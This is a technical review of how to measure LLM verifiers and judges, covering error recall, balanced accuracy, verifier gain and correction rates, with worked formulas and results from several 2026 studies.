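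This design gives a fair comparison between verifiers, because they all judge the same errors. It doesn't give a fair comparison between generators, because their wrong answers differ and often concern different questions. It also requires that the answers marked wrong really are wrong. An expert agreed with 98 of 100 labels from Jin and colleagues, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites a study in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct.

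### Planted errors

When researchers insert the errors themselves, they know where each one is. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) drew up 62 categories of error, from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims. He then planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had language models and two commercial tools review them. He made some errors by altering passages and others by deleting text, such as an explanation of how a paper's main measure was calculated. A language model checked whether each review comment matched a planted error.

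The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

Litvak writes that "recall is now measurable; precision is not". The original papers had flaws of their own, which Litvak didn't assess, so a comment that matches no planted error may still be right. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors with 512 comments, and Reviewer3 caught 30 with 125. Across the eleven systems, the number of comments and the number of planted errors caught have a correlation of 0.82. This could be because better reviewers notice more real problems, or because systems that comment on more passages hit more planted errors by chance.

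In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) obtained almost the same top score with errors planted in papers from eight fields. Their best system caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. They also offered the review system to the public and collected votes on its comments. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, but most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points, which do not affect recall.

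These scores depend heavily on which errors the researcher plants. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy to catch that the models quickly reached the top of the scale, so he replaced it with subtler ones. A score of 71 out of 100 is therefore useful for comparing systems on the same errors, but it doesn't estimate the share of real errors that GPT-5.5 would catch.

Planted errors may also leave traces. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) is a benchmark with contradictions that a language model inserted into papers. Human raters examined 50 of the contradictions and judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written.

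Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, compared planted and natural errors in the same system. GPT-5.1 answered questions by querying databases, and a score based on several checks determined whether each answer was withheld. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, with 60 examples of each. Fixed rules caught all the errors of four kinds, such as a reference to a database table that doesn't exist. Detecting the other four kinds required a language model's judgement. In the table, the "Correct answers withheld" column gives the share of each kind's 60 answers that were withheld before the errors were planted. In the last row, it gives the share of all correct answers that were withheld.

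| Type of error | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong time period | 90.0% | 41.7% | 48 |
| Planted: wrong calculation, such as a sum instead of an average | 75.0% | 38.3% | 37 |
| Planted: answer to a different question | 75.0% | 33.3% | 42 |
| Planted: incomplete answer | 70.0% | 33.3% | 37 |
| Natural errors | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8 |

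The difference column is Youden's J. The score was much better than chance at detecting planted errors, but only slightly better at detecting GPT-5.1's own. One likely reason is that the planted errors were all in answers to questions GPT-5.1 had got right, while its own errors probably occurred more often on difficult or ambiguous questions. The labels for GPT-5.1's own errors also came from a language model.

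### Matched faulty and correct answers

A third design pairs each error with correct answers that resemble it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document. They used 48 cases in which one internet technical standard had replaced another, and took the correct labels from the publisher's index. Every question asked which document specified a certain subject on a given date.

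For each replacement, Shah and colleagues wrote one faulty answer, which cited the old standard after it had been replaced, and three kinds of correct answer. The first cited the new standard. The second, called a date control, repeated the faulty answer but changed the date in the question to before the replacement. The third, a decoy, cited an older standard that a newer one had amended but not replaced. A judge that objects to every old document would catch the faulty answers but wrongly reject the date controls, and one that objects whenever a newer document exists would wrongly reject the decoys.

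The table gives results for judges that saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. All counts are out of 48. The result for Qwen comes from a pilot without decoys.

| Judge | Faulty answers caught | False alarms on date controls | False alarms on decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 43 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 3 | 9 |
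| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0 | 6 |

Qwen flagged nearly every old citation whatever the date, so its verdicts didn't indicate whether the document was still in force. Yet its error recall is almost as high as Gemini's and higher than Claude's. When Shah and colleagues added two worked examples to its prompt, its false alarms on date controls fell from 43 to 5. Its catches, calculated from the published difference between the two rates, rose only from 42 to 43, so error recall alone would have missed almost all of the improvement.

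Shah and colleagues counted a catch only when the judge gave the right reason. This rule matters most for false alarms. Claude objected to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the new standard, but none of its objections was that the standard was out of date. Its false-alarm rate on these answers is therefore 40% if every objection counts and zero if only relevant ones do.

Matching gives the clearest evidence of what a judge is responding to, but only for errors that have a natural correct counterpart. The test covers one kind of mistake in one collection of documents. The matching was also incomplete, because new standards usually repeat much of the summary of the standard they replace, while the amendments in the decoys don't. A judge could partly distinguish replacements from amendments by how similar the summaries look.

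### How the mix of errors changes error recall

In all three designs, error recall does not depend on the number of correct outputs, but it still depends on which errors the generator makes. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a benchmark's automatic grader caught 91% of the faults that researchers had planted in the work of clinical AI agents, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. If half the faults had been of this kind, the grader's recall could not have exceeded 50%. A rule-based checker flagged nine of 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted, and in all nine the agent had failed to look up a laboratory result it needed.

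If w(k) is the share of a generator's errors that belong to group k, then

error recall = sum over all k of w(k) × TNR(k).

These weights change when a generator improves more on some groups of problems than on others. In a hypothetical test with 600 easy and 400 hard problems, a verifier might catch 80% of errors on the easy problems and 40% on the hard ones.

| Generator | Accuracy p | Errors on easy problems | Errors on hard problems | Errors caught | Error recall |
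|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.52 | 240 | 240 | 192 + 96 = 288 | 0.60 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 10 | 90 | 8 + 36 = 44 | 0.44 |

The strong generator makes fewer errors of both kinds, but it has eliminated nearly all the easy ones. Error recall therefore falls by 16 points, even though the verifier is as good as before on each kind of problem. The same effect lowered the pooled AUROC when a generator improved on hard problems, and half of it carries over to balanced accuracy through TNR.

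### Reweighting to a fixed mix

Researchers can remove this effect by calculating error recall separately for each group of problems and averaging the results with the same weights for every generator. Epidemiologists use this method, called direct standardisation, to compare death rates in populations with different age distributions. With equal weights on easy and hard problems, the verifier's error recall is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60 for both generators. With a tenth of the weight on easy problems, it is 0.44 for both.

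The choice of weights matters when the rates within the groups also change. Suppose the verifier caught 90% of the strong generator's errors on easy problems and 35% on hard ones. With equal weights, its recall would be 0.625 on the strong generator and 0.60 on the weak one, so it would appear to do better on the strong generator. With a tenth of the weight on easy problems, it would appear to do worse, with a recall of 0.405 on the strong generator and 0.44 on the weak one. Researchers should therefore publish the rate for each group along with the average.

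Shah and colleagues' results can be reweighted in this way because they report separate rates for standards that kept their predecessor's title and standards that changed it. Claude caught 30 of 33 faults in the first group and 7 of 15 in the second. Gemma caught 29 of 33 and 2 of 15. Overall, Claude's recall was 0.77 and Gemma's was 0.65. In a collection where 80% of replacements have a new title, the same rates would give 0.56 and 0.28. Shah and colleagues note that a contract amendment may look nothing like the original agreement, so such collections are plausible. The reweighted figures are rough, however, because the second group has only 15 cases.

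Reweighting makes small groups more influential. In the invented example, the strong generator made only ten errors on easy problems. Giving those ten errors half the total weight raises the standard error of the verifier's error recall on that generator's outputs from about 0.05 to 0.07. If the generator had made no errors on easy problems, there would be no recall rate for that group to reweight.

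The method also can't correct for differences within a group. Two generators may both fail on hard problems, one with an obvious slip and the other with a convincing argument that has a subtle gap. GPT-4's invented citations, for example, were harder to catch than GPT-3.5's. *Hard2Verify* found that three verifiers caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than errors by the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues compared errors on the same problems, which removes differences in the problems but not in how well the errors are hidden.

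Finally, researchers often don't know the real mix of errors. Litvak planted equal numbers of errors in each category, although some kinds are probably much more common in published papers than others. He suggests estimating how common each kind is by counting the errors that AI reviewers find in real papers, then dividing by the share of planted errors of that kind that they catch. Suppose experts confirm 20 statistical errors and 20 omissions found by the reviewers, who catch 80% of planted statistical errors but only 10% of planted omissions. The estimated totals are then 25 statistical errors and 200 omissions. Recall on this mix would be 40/225, or 18%, compared with 45% on an even mix.

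This calculation assumes that reviewers catch planted and natural errors of the same kind equally often, which was far from true in Venkat and Anjali's system. As Litvak acknowledges, the calculation also fails for any kind of error that no reviewer catches, because the estimate would require dividing by zero.

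## The case for keeping the error rate in the measure

Balanced accuracy, AUROC and error recall all leave out how often the generator is wrong, but a developer deciding whether to run a verifier needs to know it. Suppose a verifier catches 60% of errors and costs the same for every output it reads. It catches 300 errors in 1,000 outputs from a generator that is right half the time, but only six in 1,000 outputs from a generator that is right 99% of the time. Error recall is the same in both cases, even though the developer catches fifty times as many errors for the same money with the first generator.

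A measure for this decision has to describe the generator and the verifier together. If the verifier filters outputs, the natural choice is verifier gain, which is acceptance precision minus generator accuracy. If its flags trigger corrections, the natural choice is how much correction lowers the error rate.

### How verifier gain depends on the generator

Let FAR stand for the false acceptance rate, and let q again be the acceptance rate, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FAR. Acceptance precision is p × TPR/q, so

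gain = p × TPR/q − p = p × (TPR − q)/q.

The difference TPR − q equals (1 − p) × (TPR − FAR), and TPR − FAR is Youden's J. Therefore

gain = p(1 − p) × J/(p × TPR + (1 − p) × FAR).

The gain is zero when the generator is always wrong, because there are no correct outputs to select, and zero when it is always right, because there are no errors to remove. In between it has a single peak. The gain equals J divided by TPR/(1 − p) + FAR/p, and that sum is smallest when p/(1 − p) = √(FAR/TPR). The peak is therefore at

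p = √FAR/(√TPR + √FAR),

where the gain is (√TPR − √FAR)/(√TPR + √FAR).

For the lenient verifier (TPR = 0.90, TNR = 0.60), the gain peaks at 0.20 when p = 0.40. It is 0.10 at both p = 0.10 and p = 0.80, and 0.027 at p = 0.95. For any verifier better than guessing, the gain peaks below p = 0.5, so once a generator is right more than half the time, a verifier with fixed rates adds less as the generator improves.

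For any given generator, the gain depends on TPR and FAR only through their ratio, the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct. A verifier with a higher ratio therefore has a higher gain. The lenient and strict verifiers both have J = 0.50, but their ratios are 2.25 and 6, so at p = 0.5 their gains are 0.19 and 0.36.

Verifier gain does not measure how many correct outputs the verifier rejects. A verifier that accepts 6% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones has the same ratio as the strict verifier, and so the same gain. But at p = 0.5 it accepts only 3.5% of outputs, so a user would need about 29 attempts on average to get one accepted, compared with about three for the strict verifier.

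### Predicted and actual gains from resampling

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* uses verifier gain as its main measure. It tests 37 open-weight language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including 16 base models and 21 that had further training after pre-training. The models solved problems from nine data sets: three synthetic tasks (logic formulas, Sudoku and matrix multiplication), two sets of mathematics problems, and four sets of questions on common sense, science and social science. As verifiers, they read a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about the answer and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

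The researchers tested whether verifier gain predicts the benefit of rejection sampling. They took the three smallest models from each of four post-trained families and paired every generator with every verifier, for a total of 144 pairs. The generator attempted each problem until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times. If the verifier accepted none, the last attempt counted. Across the pairs, predicted and actual gain were considerably more strongly correlated with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three.

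A short calculation explains why more attempts help. With a limit of N attempts, the procedure returns an unfiltered answer only if the verifier rejects the first N − 1. For a single problem and independent attempts,

gain with N attempts = gain × (1 − (1 − q)^(N − 1)).

If the verifier accepts 45% of answers, as the lenient one does at p = 0.10, three attempts achieve 70% of the full gain and ten achieve over 99%. If it accepts 10% of answers, three attempts achieve 19% and ten achieve 61%.

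This formula applies to one problem at a time, whereas *When Does Verification Pay Off?* calculates precision over a whole data set. The pooled figure can overstate the gain from resampling. In the earlier example, a generator gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy problem and one of ten on a hard problem. A verifier that accepts every answer to the easy problem and none to the hard one has a precision of 0.90. Since the generator's accuracy is 0.50, the verifier's calculated gain is 0.40. But resampling with this verifier leaves accuracy at 0.50.

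The paper also describes verifier gain as a bound on the possible improvement, but the pooled figure is not a bound. If the verifier accepts every answer to the easy problem but only correct answers to the hard one, the pooled gain is 0.41, but unlimited resampling would gain 0.45. The correlation across 144 pairs supports using the measure to compare pairs, though a strong correlation is possible even if every predicted gain is double the actual gain. Zhou and colleagues calculate precision for each problem separately, which is closer to what resampling does.

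### Verifier accuracy and solving ability

Among the 21 post-trained models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, better solvers also tended to be more accurate verifiers. But gain was smallest when models verified their own answers, and in that setting it did not increase with solving ability. It increased slightly with solving ability when models verified others in the same family, and was largest when the verifier came from a different family. The researchers conclude that a verifier's accuracy is not a reliable guide to how much it can improve a generator.

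The error rate alone could produce much of this contrast. When a model verifies its own answers, p is its solving accuracy. If all models had the same TPR and the same TNR, with TPR above TNR, the correlation between solving and verification accuracy would be exactly 1. With TPR = 0.90 and TNR = 0.60, a model that solves 20% of problems would have a verification accuracy of 0.66 and a gain of 0.16. A model that solves 70% would have an accuracy of 0.81 and a gain of 0.14. Verification accuracy would rise with solving ability while gain stayed almost level, even though both models are equally good at verification.

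However, better solvers had a higher false acceptance rate on their own answers and on those of their own family, and a slightly lower one on other families' answers. When both these rates and the mix of correct and incorrect answers change, the share of the correlation due to the base rate depends on which model's rates are held fixed. Suppose a weak model with p = 0.30 has TPR = 0.80 and TNR = 0.60, and a strong model with p = 0.80 has TPR = 0.95 and TNR = 0.50. Their accuracies on their own answers are 0.66 and 0.86. The weak model's rates would give an accuracy of 0.76 on the strong model's mix, so the mix accounts for half of the rise. The strong model's rates would give only 0.635 on the weak model's mix, below the weak model's own 0.66, so by this comparison the mix accounts for more than the whole rise.

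The correlation is better evidence where verifiers judged generators from other families. Every verifier judged the same set of generators, except those from its own family, so all of them saw similar mixes of correct and wrong answers. The error rate can therefore explain little of the difference between verifiers.

The paper also reports that verifier accuracy was higher on data sets that models solved more often, which the researchers summarise as easy tasks being easy to verify. The base rate could produce this correlation even for verifiers from other families, because p differs between data sets in every setting. The results for gain are more informative. Outside self-verification, gain was also higher on easier tasks. If TPR and FAR were fixed, gain would fall as p rose on any task that models solve more than half the time, so a rise in that range means that the verifiers' ratio of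 TPR to FAR improved.

The researchers offer two explanations for the small gains from self-verification. One is that verifiers accept wrong answers that resemble their own. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, the verifier accepted more wrong answers and gained less when the two models' solutions were more similar. The other is that some models already check their work while solving, so a second check may find little that the first one missed. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The evidence for the second explanation is weaker because it compares only four families, which differ in many other ways.

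### Gaps scaled by the remaining errors

A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point from any verifier. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this example in *Mind the Gap* to argue for a relative measure. Their absolute gap is the improvement in accuracy from filtering or reweighting a generator's answers by the verifier's scores. Their relative gap divides the improvement on each problem by the generator's error rate on that problem, then averages across problems.

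Scaling removes the ceiling on the measure but not its dependence on the generator. Among accepted answers, the share of errors is (1 − p) × FAR/q. Dividing by the original error rate leaves FAR/q, so

gain/(1 − p) = 1 − FAR/q.

As p goes from 0 to 1, the acceptance rate q goes from FAR to TPR, and the scaled gain rises from 0 to 1 − FAR/TPR. For the lenient verifier, it rises from 0.11 at p = 0.10 to 0.54 at p = 0.95, while J stays at 0.50. When the generator is mostly wrong, the accepted answers are still mostly wrong, so filtering removes only a small part of the error rate.

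This matters for the main finding of Song and colleagues, who had base models from 2023 and 2024 verify their own answers, 128 per problem. With some verification methods, such as reasoning about an answer and then rating it from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew with the computing power used in pre-training, while the absolute gap showed no clear trend. But models with more pre-training also solve more problems, which raises the relative gap even if verification does not improve.

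The table gives their results for Alibaba's Qwen-2 on GSM8K, keeping only answers that the model rated 8 or higher. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and the relative gap, assuming all problems are equally hard.

| Qwen-2 model | Generator accuracy | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap | Implied TPR/FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.64 | 1.6% | 1.06 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.78 | 10.0% | 1.23 |
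| 7B | 76.4% | 1.97 | 13.7% | 1.21 |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.08 | 14.3% | 1.20 |

The smallest model could hardly verify, and the 1.5B model did much better. From the 1.5B to the 72B model, the relative gap rose by over 40% while the implied ratio stayed about the same, so the rise in generator accuracy is enough to explain the larger gap. But the implied ratio for Meta's Llama-2 rose from 1.03 to 1.08 and then 1.29 over its three sizes, so some of the reported growth is probably real. These ratios are rough, partly because the relative gap is undefined on a problem that the generator always solves.

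The published relative gaps are also not all comparable. For multiple-choice verification, which uses the probability of the word "Correct" as the score, they equal the overall gap divided by the overall error rate. For example, Qwen-1.5 72B has a gap of 4.84 points and an error rate of 25.45%, which gives the published relative gap of 19.0%. For the methods that reason first, the published figures don't match this calculation and seem to follow the per-problem definition.

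Song and colleagues also paired each verifier with several generators and found that the absolute gap shrank as the generator became more capable, which they attribute to errors becoming harder to detect. A verifier whose own error rates were fixed would show the same decline once generators are right more than half the time, as Qwen-2 is on GSM8K from the 7B model upward. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K is only 12%, 22% and 48% for the three sizes, and over most of that range such a verifier's gap would normally grow as the generator improved. A decline among generators this weak is therefore better evidence that their errors had become harder to detect.

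The gap can also be near zero when the generator still makes many errors. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of the questions correctly, but its gap was at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that verifying a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Another possibility is that the model gave nearly the same answer to a question every time, which would leave a verifier nothing to choose between. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, by contrast, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%.

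### Verification accuracy minus generator accuracy

Papers also use "generation-verification gap" for a quantity with no precision in it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, study how language models learn to state facts and to judge statements of fact. For a model that checks its own answers, they define the gap as its verification accuracy on those answers minus its accuracy in producing them. In the notation used so far, this is

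p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR − p = (1 − p) × TNR − p × (1 − TPR).

This measure is the verifier's raw accuracy minus the accuracy of accepting everything, so it is positive only when more than half of the verifier's flags are justified. The table compares it with the other two measures for the lenient verifier.

| Generator accuracy p | Verifier gain | Gain/(1 − p) | Verification accuracy minus p |
|---|---|---|---|
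| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.027 | 0.54 | −0.065 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.55 | −0.093 |

As the generator improves, the first measure rises and then falls, the second keeps rising and the third keeps falling. Papers can therefore disagree about whether the "gap" grows or shrinks even when their verifiers do not differ. Davidson and colleagues write that with several samples per question, their gap measures how much the verifier improves on the generator. That interpretation fails for strong generators. At p = 0.95 their gap is negative, but keeping only accepted answers still raises accuracy by 2.7 points.

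In their main analysis, Davidson and colleagues use a different definition, in which users propose answers and the model judges them, so the error rate is the share of proposals that are wrong. They subtract the accuracy of a verifier that always gives the more common verdict from the model's accuracy. On basketball results from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If half the proposals are wrong, its accuracy is 0.84, which is 0.34 more than always giving one verdict would score. If only one in ten is wrong, its accuracy is 0.81, below the 0.90 it would get by always accepting.

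The experiments use equal numbers of correct and wrong proposals, so the verification score is a balanced accuracy. That suits the question of whether a model learns to verify a fact before it can state it. Eight open models were trained on 150 invented facts, and verification came first in all of them. The comparison still has to allow for guessing, because a model that has learned none of the facts scores about 50% on verification and close to zero on recall.

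### Verifiers that trigger corrections

A flag can also lead the generator to try again. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that finds checkable claims, such as a molecular formula, in a model's answer and compares them with reference databases. When a claim doesn't match, the program gives the model the reference value and prompts it to correct the answer. They tested four language models on 528 prompts.

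The final error rate depends on four properties of the system as well as the original error rate. Let r be the repair rate, the share of flagged errors that the model corrects, and b the breakage rate, the share of wrongly flagged correct answers that it makes wrong. An error remains unless the verifier catches it and the model repairs it, and a correct answer becomes wrong only if the verifier flags it and the model breaks it. Therefore

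new error rate = (1 − p) × (1 − TNR × r) + p × (1 − TPR) × b.

For molecular formulas, the original error rate was 22%, the verifier caught 82% of errors, and the models repaired 97% of those. Without the second term, the formula gives 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 4.5%. The observed rate was 4%.

The formula is less exact than Polat and colleagues suggest. For formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), the verifier caught only 19% of errors. Repairing all of those errors would have lowered the error rate from 31% to about 25%, but the observed rate was 24%. Presumably some answers that the verifier hadn't flagged also changed between runs.

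Formation energies also show why a verifier's own scores may not be enough. Polat and colleagues added a second check that flagged answers when repeated samples disagreed. Error recall rose from 19% to about 94% where the program could extract a value, but the error rate didn't fall, for two reasons. The new check raised many false alarms. For Claude Sonnet 5, it flagged 94% of all answers and 94% of the correct ones. The check also provided no reference value, so only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after another attempt. Balanced accuracy would have revealed the false alarms but not the lack of a reference value.

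### When checking does more harm than good

The second term in the correction formula becomes more important as errors become rarer. Checking reduces the error rate only if

(1 − p)/p > (1 − TPR) × b/(TNR × r).

This invented example uses the measured detection and repair rates for molecular formulas, and assumes that the verifier flags 10% of correct answers and the model breaks 10% of those flagged answers. The right-hand side is then 0.01/0.795 = 0.0126, which corresponds to an error rate of about 1.2%. Below that rate, checking breaks more answers than it repairs. Among 10,000 answers with 100 errors, it would repair about 80 errors and break 99 correct answers.

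Equivalently, flag precision must be above b/(b + r), or about 9% in this example. The best model in *HALLMARK* has a flag precision of 16%, which would be enough at these repair and breakage rates. Correction can still improve accuracy when many flags are false alarms, as long as the generator rarely replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

Polat and colleagues observed this kind of harm with generators that made almost no errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right on all 35 physical constants without checking, but with checking, GPT-5.5 lost two (94.3% accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 5 lost one (97.1%). These differences are too small to be statistically significant, but every loss came from flagging a correct answer as wrong. Correcting an outdated reference value eliminated the losses for these two models.

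Checking can also do harm at higher error rates. In 52 tasks that required a further step, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, accuracy was 83% without checking and 80% with it, again not a significant difference. Errors in a formula or similar claim had made 9% of the final answers wrong. Checking corrected 28% of these, or about 2.5 answers in every 100, but it made 8% of the correct answers wrong, or about 6.6 in every 100. Most flags concerned details that didn't affect the final answer. When Polat and colleagues extended the verifier to the final calculation, accuracy rose to 90%.

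### Whether the verifier itself has changed

The main objection to keeping the error rate in the measure is that readers cannot tell from the result whether the verifier has become better or worse. The lenient verifier's gain falls from 0.20 to 0.027 when the generator's p rises from 0.40 to 0.95, although the verifier's TPR and TNR stay the same. A much better verifier, with TPR = 0.95 and TNR = 0.90, would also appear to decline. Its gain at p = 0.95 is only 0.044, because no verifier can gain more than 0.05 there.

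Defenders of verifier gain can reply that a developer deciding whether to deploy a verifier doesn't need to know why the gain is small. If filtering adds 2.7 points and costs more than that is worth, the developer should drop the verifier, whether it is poor or there are few errors left to catch. The developer can't make that decision from a high J alone, but also can't conclude from a low gain that the verifier has deteriorated.

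Researchers who do want to know the cause can recover it if a paper reports the generator's accuracy and the verifier's acceptance rate alongside the gain. Adding p to the gain gives the acceptance precision, and then

TPR = precision × q/p and FAR = (1 − precision) × q/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, q = 0.875 and a gain of 0.027, precision is 0.977, so TPR = 0.90 and FAR = 0.40. The researcher can then calculate the gain the verifier's old rates would have produced on the new generator and compare it with the measured gain.

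The calculation is sensitive to rounding when the generator is very accurate. If the paper had rounded the gain to 0.03, the same formula would give a FAR of 0.35, and the verifier would seem to catch 65% of errors instead of 60%. Papers on strong generators should therefore publish the four counts in the outcome table so that readers can calculate both the gain and the verifier's own rates.

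## Does a verifier's discrimination stay the same when the generator improves?

A researcher can compare a verifier's TPR and TNR on two generators to see whether the rates have changed. If both rates stay the same, one labelled test set is enough to predict raw accuracy, precision and gain at any error rate from their formulas. If the rates change but AUROC doesn't, the verifier still separates correct outputs from wrong ones as well as before, and a new threshold can restore the old rates. If AUROC also falls, neither correcting for the error rate nor changing the threshold can make up the loss.

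### Fifteen generators on the same problems

Zhou and colleagues measured how the rates change by pairing fifteen verifiers with fifteen generators. Besides the 2,347 mathematics problems, they used 1,196 questions from MMLU-Pro and 901 problems in logic, reading and graduate-level science, twelve benchmarks in all. Fourteen of the models were open-weight, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the fifteenth was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

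Generators fail on different problems, and this alone can change error recall, as in the earlier example of easy and hard problems. To remove this effect, Zhou and colleagues calculated TNR only on problems where every generator had at least one wrong solution among its 64 attempts, and TPR only on problems where every generator had at least one correct solution. For each problem, they drew one wrong solution for TNR, or one correct solution for TPR, from each generator, so every problem had the same weight. They averaged the results of eight draws.

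When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, its TNR was 0.68 on wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.17 on those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. TPR rose slightly as generators improved; it was above 0.7 for most verifier-generator pairs and approached 1 for the strongest generators. The pattern was the same in all three subject areas and for nearly all verifiers.

Verifiers also rejected a smaller share of the errors from stronger generators when Zhou and colleagues changed the verifier or its instructions. This happened with a much larger verifier, Qwen3-235B, and with Qwen2.5-72B under two other prompts, one of which told it to solve the problem before judging the solution. It also happened with two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before the verdict, although the paper's heatmaps suggest that their TNR fell less.

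The fall from 0.68 to 0.17 may be partly due to differences in model family. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B are both Qwen models, while the weaker generator is a Llama model, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that verifiers accept more wrong answers when the answers resemble their own. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, which also appears with verifiers from other families.

### How much of the fall in gain comes from the error rate

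A lower TNR reduces the gain from filtering, but so does a lower generator error rate. Zhou and colleagues examined this gain with GPT-4o as the verifier on 181 mathematics problems that the fifteen models solved 70–80% of the time on average. The gain was largest for weak-to-medium generators. Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B before filtering and 2.5 points less accurate afterwards. Across whole data sets, filtering closed 30–50% of the gap for most pairs of a weaker and a stronger generator.

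Zhou and colleagues attribute the peak to the falling TNR. But the gain formula predicts a peak even when the verifier's rates are fixed, and it can also reproduce the narrowing gap. Suppose the two Gemma models had solved 60.0% and 70.3% of the problems, and GPT-4o had a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.89 on both. If all problems were equally hard, filtering would have raised their accuracies to 92.8% and 95.3%, again a gap of 2.5 points. The lenient verifier from the earlier sections (TPR = 0.90, TNR = 0.60) would have reduced the gap from 10.3 to 7.0 points, or by about 32%.

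Changes in a verifier's TPR and TNR matter most when the generator is strong. In another invented case, a verifier has a TPR of 0.85 and a TNR of 0.68 on a generator that is right half the time, and filtering adds 23 points. With the same rates on a generator that is right 90% of the time, filtering would add 6 points. If the TPR on the second generator were 0.99 and the TNR 0.17, filtering would add only 1.5. The lower error rate alone accounts for about 17 of the 21 points lost, but the changed TPR and TNR remove three quarters of the remaining 6-point gain.

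### Three explanations for a falling TNR

A stronger generator's errors may be harder to distinguish from correct work. Its outputs may also look better whether or not they are right, so the verifier accepts more correct and incorrect outputs, as it would with a lower threshold. Or its errors may come from problems on which the verifier catches fewer errors. The table shows what each explanation alone predicts for TNR when a strong generator replaces a weak one. "Matched TPR" means that the verifier has a separate threshold for each generator, set so that it accepts the same share of correct outputs from both.

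| Explanation | Same threshold, all problems | Same threshold, same problems | Matched TPR, all problems | Matched TPR, same problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtler errors | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Moved threshold | Falls | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| Changed mix of problems | Falls | Steady | Falls | Steady |

Zhou and colleagues used the same problems for every generator but did not hold the TPR fixed, so a changed mix of problems can't explain their result, but either of the other explanations could. They also included only problems that even the strongest generator got wrong at least once, which favours hard problems and may favour problems with a wrong reference answer.

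Zhou and colleagues favour the explanation that stronger generators make subtler errors. One of their examples asks for the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick one of the first six primes at random. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even when adding up the probabilities and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution. Zhou and colleagues argue that strong generators contradict themselves less often, and that an early mistake, such as a missed case, carries through an otherwise coherent solution.

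To test this on a larger scale, they used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong solutions for three kinds of surface-level error: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These errors became less common as generators improved. The comparison used one wrong solution per problem from each generator, so differences in the problems don't explain the trend.

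The count supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the fall in TNR it accounts for. GPT-4.1-mini is also a language model checking solutions, so it may overlook mistakes in well-written ones for the same reason the verifiers do. The trend is also a correlation across fifteen generators that differ in many ways, including how polished their writing is. A more direct test would take one generator's wrong solutions and compare how often verifiers reject those with a surface-level error and those without.

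### Testing for a moved threshold

TPR rose only slightly while TNR fell sharply. A moved threshold could still explain both changes, because even a large shift can barely change TPR when it is already close to 1.

The two-bell-curve model makes this precise. If z is the inverse of Φ, the earlier calculation of d′ from a verifier's two rates becomes

d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR).

When TNR falls from 0.68 to 0.17, z(TNR) falls from 0.47 to −0.95, a drop of 1.42. For d′ to stay the same, z(TPR) must rise by 1.42. A verifier that accepted 85% of the weak generator's correct solutions would have to accept 99.3% of the strong generator's.

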